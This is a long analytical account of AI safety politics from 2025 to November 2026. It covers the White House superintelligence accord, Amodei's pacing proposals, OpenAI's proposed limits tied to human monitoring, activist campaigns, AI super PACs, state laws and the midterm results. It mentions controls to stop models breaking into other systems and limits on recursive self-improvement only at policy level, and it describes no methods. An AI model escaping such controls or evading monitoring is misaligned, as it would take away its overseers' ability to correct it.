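The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. It had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

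Other Republicans told the companies to deal with the problem themselves. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium and said that developers had a responsibility to make AI safe. David Sacks, who designed the administration's hands-off policy, replied to Amodei that the companies were the frontier, so they could slow down without pretending to need anyone's permission. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) describes both responses.

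Any company can slow itself down, as Sacks said, but it is harder for companies to slow down together, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break competition law. Saunders points out that Congress already had a bill to deal with this, but the AI bill that House leaders had scheduled for a vote that week was about who pays for electricity infrastructure.

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The companies promised four layers of checks:

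- controls on models during training and use, including controls to stop them from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team to test whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to do the same;
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed.

The accord created no new legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). He also praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing" (ABP Live, *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*). The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. They did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, but they promised to meet regularly to develop standards (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

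Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" in a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. He could support it without changing his mind about a slowdown, because it put no limit on the speed of development. Companies that had not endorsed Amodei's plan had now agreed to something close to its first step, but they faced no penalty for breaking the promise. Because the accord had no legal force, it also could not protect companies from competition law if they went on to the second step.

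### The delay and the proposals of November

The developers kept releasing models that autumn. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's hostile article *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The Bulgarian news site Actualno reported that Anthropic released new versions of its two leading models in November. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion.

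Eleven days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no particular incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse.

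In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a power to slow frontier development when safety falls behind. The table compares these principles with the accord.

| | White House accord | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | An independent auditor or evaluator works with each company | Government agencies, or organisations they license, test models |
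| If safeguards are inadequate | The company fixes them | The law blocks training or release of models above certain levels of ability |
| Use of new models to build their successors | No limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator can extend |
| Legal force | None | Binding on frontier developers |

Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days, during which it will not use a new frontier model for research on future models, except for safety work.

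To illustrate such a rule with invented numbers, suppose AI takes a fixed time to help build a better model, and the full wait is added to every round.

| Time to build the next model | Rounds a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 3.7 |

The rule has its largest effect if AI can build its successors very quickly, which is the case Amodei fears. While people still do much of the work and each round takes months, a 14-day wait has little effect on Anthropic. The table also overstates the effect, because developers could keep using the previous model while they waited for the new one.

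A few hours after Amodei's proposal, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the company proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control to it, and asked other developers to make the same commitment, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

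OpenAI proposed to set its thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model gives the first correct word a probability of one half and the second one eighth, its perplexity is the square root of 16 (2 times 8), or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words.

According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also could not check OpenAI's published figures, and the company did not say how anyone would enforce its limits. In 2003, Hibbard could not tell Yudkowsky what AI inspectors should look for. The developers now had a possible answer in perplexity, though a rather poor one if their models improve mainly by reasoning.

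### Did the companies have influence?

The companies' defenders can compare Amodei's appeal with the open letter of March 2023, after which no major laboratory announced a pause. In 2026 the heads of several rival companies supported Amodei within days, OpenAI copied his commitment, and the president and the Speaker had to respond. Amodei could also describe the behaviour of models that few outsiders had examined.

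But circumstances had changed as well as the speaker. By September 2026 people had heard about real intrusions, and some of the evidence came from a victim and a newspaper. Alberto thinks Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, had already made concern about AI safety mainstream. Coxon's example suggests that a person may gain standing by working at a frontier company and use it by leaving. The appeal also influenced competitors more than it influenced the government, which endorsed the companies' self-policing and declined to restrain them.

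Critics reply that the companies were asking for help with a race they had helped to create. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that a leading company can do more to pull its rivals towards better practices, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He calls his strategy a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations.

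The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but worries that recruits may name the practices they think Anthropic wants to hear about. He objects more strongly to the bargain as a whole, arguing that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as safety, and that even its own safety standard is woefully inadequate. Testing Amodei's claim that Anthropic has lowered the overall risk requires comparing this world with one in which the company never existed. Amodei's recruiting story is some evidence that rivals copy good practices, but it does not show how much sooner dangerous models arrived.

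OpenAI, too, was trying to speed up the improvement of AI while asking for a limit on it. On 21 September, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared international standards under American leadership. The company also listed building an automated AI researcher among its main goals, while looking for ways to keep people involved in improving AI.

Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find that out. The February revision is another reason to doubt the promise, although Anthropic has since delayed a model when no pledge required it to.

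Amodei called that six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But it is only about a ninth of the extra year that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk, and it delays only Anthropic's models. A company that slows down alone can therefore lose much of its lead and still do little to slow the field.

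The charge of self-interest takes two forms. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argued that rules written for companies with large legal teams let established companies shut out newcomers. Hot Air's partisan opinion column *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that the outside evaluators would come from a network of organisations with ties to Anthropic, its investors and effective altruism.

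Amodei's proposals on liability and state law count against the first form. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, whereas a company seeking protection would normally want federal law to override state law. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed the law. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would restrict the leaders more than the companies behind them. Still, a firm that has just raised $81 billion can pay for audits more easily than a newcomer can.

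The conflict of interest described in the second form is real, but it doesn't show that the evaluators would be lenient. Many qualified inspectors have worked for the companies or taken money from the same donors. Government agencies that hired their own experts would reduce the problem. Limited access is a more immediate difficulty. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators, but thezvi reports that neither it nor OpenAI has let them see everything an employee can, partly to protect trade secrets. Inspectors who see less than employees do will find it harder to reassure a rival.

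Some critics dismissed Amodei's appeal as marketing for the share sale. Anthropic had repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to *Anthropic* (2026), a report in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's trading is weak evidence about motives, but investors evidently did not expect the six-week delay to cost the company much. They may object more to a longer delay, and Anthropic has said it will extend this one if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

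Democrats take control of both houses of Congress that month, after an election on which Anthropic also spent money. They could pass a law on AI, but Trump may not welcome it (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Amodei now needs their votes for every part of his plan that Anthropic cannot carry out alone.

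## Campaigns and election money, 2025 to November 2026

Before Amodei asked Congress for a law in November 2026, two rival political networks had spent more than $100 million trying to influence congressional elections. Campaign groups with far less money were trying to convince politicians that voters cared about the dangers of AI.

### Campaigners outside the companies

By 2026 PauseAI, which is a separate organisation from PauseAI US, had organised groups in more than 15 countries. It reported thousands of supporters and volunteers, but it had operated on less than $600,000 over three years and expected to run out of money in October 2026. Its organisers train volunteers to recruit and train others. In February 2026 the group held a conference at the European Parliament, where Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member, agreed with its position but asked for more public support. PauseAI concluded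 that politicians who accept the argument still need a reason to act, and that organised voters can give them one.

ControlAI, a group based in London, focuses on politicians. Its staff brief legislators one at a time and then ask them to support its position in public. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. That was quick progress for a small group, although signing a statement commits a legislator to much less than voting for a bill.

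In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a wider audience. They argued that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should stop its development worldwide. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, and Soares went on tour to promote it. In February 2026, they discussed the subject with Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices.

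In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support for doing so. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The range of signatories gave the campaign some protection against polarisation. But the heads of the leading AI companies, who had signed the one-sentence statement of 2023, did not sign this one.

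Street protests stayed small. In 2025 a handful of activists went on hunger strike, among them Michaël Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. He told Transformer that a one-day protest put no pressure on a company. In March 2026 he organised a demonstration called Stop the AI Race outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men.

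The protesters wanted the head of each company to promise to pause if all the others did. The condition addresses the objection that a company which stops alone only helps its rivals. Anthropic had given much the same reason for dropping its own pledge a month earlier.

### Whether to join people worried about jobs and data centres

Some campaigners thought the crowds were small because the subject was too narrow. Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that conversations about extinction would not bring hundreds of people to a protest, but jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would. He thinks these concerns all stem from a few investors and executives having too much power and nobody to restrain them. He also expects Congress to pass some kind of AI law, and thinks the groups that take part will decide what is in it. John Sherman, who runs a charity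 that explains AI risk to the public, cares mainly about extinction but wants to reach people through whatever already worries them.

Anton Leicht, who had argued against a mass movement in 2025, expects such a coalition to stop addressing the danger that AI safety exists to prevent. A child-safety law or a moratorium on data centres may attract popular support without doing anything about an AI that escapes human control. He thinks the field's main assets are its credibility with experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could lose both. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that the two sides find it hard to agree even on facts such as how much water data centres use.

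The disagreement depends partly on what the coalition would ask for. If one town refuses a data centre, the company can build it in another, so local bans may do little to slow frontier AI. A law that makes developers report accidents or pay for the harm they cause would be useful both to a parent worried about chatbots and to someone worried about extinction. The disagreement also depends on who would stay in the coalition. Many parents left the campaign against nuclear tests after the 1963 treaty, and people who object to a data centre may stop campaigning once the developer withdraws.

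### An alleged attack

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had also reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years.

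PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others in AI safety also quickly condemned it, but many people outside the field made jokes or praised the attacker online. The Center for AI Safety had faced a milder controversy earlier, when it parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

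*The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of sounding an alarm before building a movement that could turn people's anger into politics. The article also notes that decades of frightening climate warnings have not produced many attacks on oil executives. A single case, based on allegations against one young man, is not enough to choose between these explanations. The experiments on radical flanks don't help much, since the activists in them did not try to hurt anyone.

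### State laws and the attempt to override them

State legislatures were a bigger threat to AI companies than protesters were. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this provision. Seventeen Republican governors had objected to it, as had child-safety groups and senators who wanted to protect musicians from AI imitations. AI safety groups were only one part of this alliance and probably could not have come close to this result alone. This gives some support to McCoy's view of coalitions, though these allies, like the atomic scientists in 1945, only had to stop a bill.

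States then passed the first American laws aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier AI. In California, Gavin Newsom signed Scott Wiener's new bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June, with a ban on developers releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the law closer to California's.

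| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Those with frontier models and yearly revenue above $500 million | Much the same |
| Safety plan | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
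| Largest fine | $1 million for each violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Both laws give officials information they would not otherwise have, which is a sensible requirement while nobody knows which restrictions will be needed. But neither law lets officials stop a company from training a dangerous model, and the fines are tiny for companies of this size.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) recounts how President Trump tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed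 a statement that federal rules already override some state laws, such as Colorado's. Alan Butler, the head of the privacy group EPIC, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws.

By the end of November 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws, but pressure on the states could still work without one. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits xAI and the Justice Department had brought against the original. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He instead attacked the AI industry's election money and won his race for the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

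*Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a House proposal from June by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas are narrower than those Trump wanted to clear of state rules, but they include most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover.

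### Two networks of super PACs

Leading the Future, the industry's network of super PACs, appeared in August 2025, less than two months after the Senate's vote. Its leaders complained about people who wanted to slow AI down and about a patchwork of state laws. They planned to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose the rest. According to The Washington Post's *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in US midterms* (2025), the network's backers also hoped to quash the debate within the technology industry about whether AI might overpower humanity.

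The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. In April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That total seems to have included promises, because federal filings record only about $75 million.

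Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry network, and shares a strategist with it, according to Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology money in elections. In 2024 Fairshake raised a very large fund, spent heavily against a few critics and helped likely allies in both parties. Other politicians could then see the risk of opposing the industry.

Advertisements in such a campaign need not mention the industry. In a Texas primary, a Leading the Future group spent about $372,000 on an advertisement calling Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the advertisement did not mention AI, though it praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China". Such an advertisement helps a candidate who will know where the help came from, but it does not persuade voters that AI needs less regulation.

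The Public First network started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead it. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a related non-profit, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)). Anthropic did not allow its money to go towards elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. A restriction like Anthropic's has limited effect, because a group that gets money for its other work can spend more of its remaining funds on campaigns.

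The networks disagreed less about policy than their advertisements suggested. Both wanted some safeguards, particularly for children, according to an article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office posted. They mainly disagreed about whether federal law should pre-empt state laws. Leading the Future wanted a single national standard, while Public First opposed blocking state laws before Congress had passed adequate protections.

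### The Bores primary

The two networks' largest contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second. Sledge counted $21.3 million in federal records for the two networks together, slightly less than the sum of these rounded figures.

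Bores's defeat was less useful to the industry than it looked, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Spending alone does not explain the result either, since Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by almost two to one. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, pointed out to Axios that Leading the Future did not celebrate, and said he thought the group knew it was not responsible for the result.

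A defeat can still frighten other politicians, which is the aim of Fairshake's method, but the campaign behind this one also caused problems for its donors. NDTV Profit reports that the fight mobilised AI safety advocates, and that Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation after OpenAI's employees objected. In October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said he would not give again. That month Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

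The networks became much more cautious in the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and ended with just over $20 million unspent.

### The results of 3 November

Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Both AI networks claimed success.

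| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races still undecided | 10 |
| Share that won | 85% | 59% |

The spending figures total $117 million. The writer Molly White's tracker lists only $79 million from AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate contests, so the networks' totals probably include state races and other costs.

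Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates who were going to win anyway. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 40% chance should expect about 41 winners even if its money changes no votes. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which earns loyalty and improves a group's record.

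Spending did not guarantee candidates' loyalty either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, wants federal "guardrails". Still, Leading the Future may have bought some access to some legislators, which is all a group needs if it mainly hopes to prevent a law.

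Public First's results are easier to connect with its aims. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel both won House seats and will bring experience of drafting AI laws, which few members of Congress have. Rutinel helped write Colorado's original AI law, and he unseated a Republican after the network spent $600,000 against his opponent. The network also supported Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has proposed evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks.

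### How much the industry spent in South Carolina

The competitive general election on which the AI industry spent the most was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Groups linked to Leading the Future backed the Republican senator Darline Graham. Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

Reports of the spending differ. NDTV Profit puts it at more than $4.1 million, and White at nearly $4.1 million. Stan reports $4.8 million from two linked super PACs. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) give the same amount in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, and say a new group called Building the Future spent it through two campaign arms in the final weeks.

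Different start dates cannot explain the gap, because White's total is lower even though she included Graham's primary runoff as well as the general election. The most likely explanations are that the lower counts missed some late filings or one of the linked committees, but none of the four accounts confirms either. It is safe to say that the industry lost after spending between $4 million and $5 million.

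### AI, data centres and the Democratic wave

Polls differed widely on how much AI mattered to voters. In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. But Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, said AI came last in his firm's post-election polling, at 1% of what drove people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

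NBC's and Buchanan's figures probably differ mostly because they come from different questions. A voter can call prices, corruption and data centres all major factors, but may say prices when asked what mattered most. NBC's figure measures how many people cared about AI at all, while Buchanan's measures how many put it first. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) is consistent with both figures, since its exit polls found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue.

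A national swing against the president's party can explain much of the outcome without reference to AI. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump and found that voters who thought the economy was bad backed Democrats. A candidate's party apparently predicted the result better than the backers' views on AI. In the closest races, most Republicans supported by the AI networks lost, whichever network backed them, according to a *Fortune* count cited by Stan. In Alabama, for example, Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques in his primary, but he later lost to the sitting Democrat.

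Some evidence suggests that opposition to data centres helped Democrats in the 2026 midterms. In August 2026 researchers surveyed 1,000 American adults and found that 65% opposed data centres in their community, including 52% of Republicans. According to their Talking Points Memo article, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), opponents were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and personal characteristics.

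That correlation is based on voting plans people reported three months before the election. Democratic candidates were already campaigning against data centres by then, so some voters may have adopted the view of a candidate they already supported. CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a data centre near them but still voted Republican. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott announced a halt to data-centre permits before the election and still lost, though his opponent called it a pause "in name only" and voters may not have believed him.

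Local ballots give a clearer result because people voted directly on data centres. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 contests, according to Mills. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

These votes did not endorse the AI safety movement's programme. When the August survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their bills, while 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and the industry. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters were angry more about a world moving out of their control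 than about any particular thing AI had done.

Yet many voters were also worried about AI itself by election day, with two-thirds telling NBC that it would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear those voters more than the industry's money. If he is right, the election may affect AI policy mainly through how politicians interpret the result, even if AI decided few seats.

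### Did campaigners create the opposition they feared?

The timing suggests that Leading the Future was a reaction more to legislation than to protest. By August 2025 New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, California's was considering SB 53, and the Senate had just refused to block such laws. The group did present itself as a response to people who wanted to slow AI down, and more cautious people in AI safety had predicted that campaigners would provoke this kind of opposition.

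AI safety advocates still bear some responsibility, because some of them had helped to draft and promote those bills. Even advisers with no interest in street protest can provoke an industry if their advice becomes law. The people who favoured quiet policy work were therefore only partly right that it avoids opponents, because it does so mostly before it succeeds.

The industry probably would have organised even without AI safety advocates. States were also considering rules on discrimination, deepfakes, chatbots and children, and Colorado had passed its law against discriminatory AI in 2024. Fairshake had already shown technology investors how to use a super PAC, and Andreessen and Horowitz, who were among its main funders, could repeat the method. AI safety advocates more clearly influenced the industry's choice of first target, Bores, who had co-written a law about catastrophic risks.

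The industry's attempt to frighten supporters of regulation also gave them a reason to raise money and an opponent to campaign against. Public First was founded in response to Leading the Future. In June 2026 a third group, Guardrails Alliance, started a super PAC to counter the industry's spending, and it spent $612,000 against a North Carolina Republican whom Leading the Future had helped in her primary.

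### First steps in Congress after the election

Members of the new Congress, which meets in January 2027, began preparing in November. Two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, launched a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. Its members plan to help write bills and to find out quickly what happened when an AI system malfunctions. Democratic committee leaders asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026).

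Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that federal rules would set a minimum and override only state laws that protect people less. She also wants developers to disclose and audit their use of AI to build new models. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, has not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without him. Her version would be close to what Amodei proposed and nearly the reverse of what the White House asked for in March. It would also create a new problem, since someone would have to decide which of two different laws protects people more.

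Legislation on data centres advanced faster than legislation on AI safety. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect electricity customers from some of the costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). William Lawrence of Michigan, a new House member, built his campaign on opposition to local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development.

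Democrats have not agreed on which committee should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined to rule out a special committee, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority. Democrats also disagree about whether to license AI companies, tax them or make them liable for harm.

Even if they all agreed, Democrats could not pass a law by themselves. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, reminded advocates of this rule two days after the election. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding the veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House. Trump's order against state AI laws and the task force it created also remain in place.

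States face fewer obstacles to regulating AI. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and those states can pass AI laws without waiting for Congress, although the Justice Department may challenge the laws in court.
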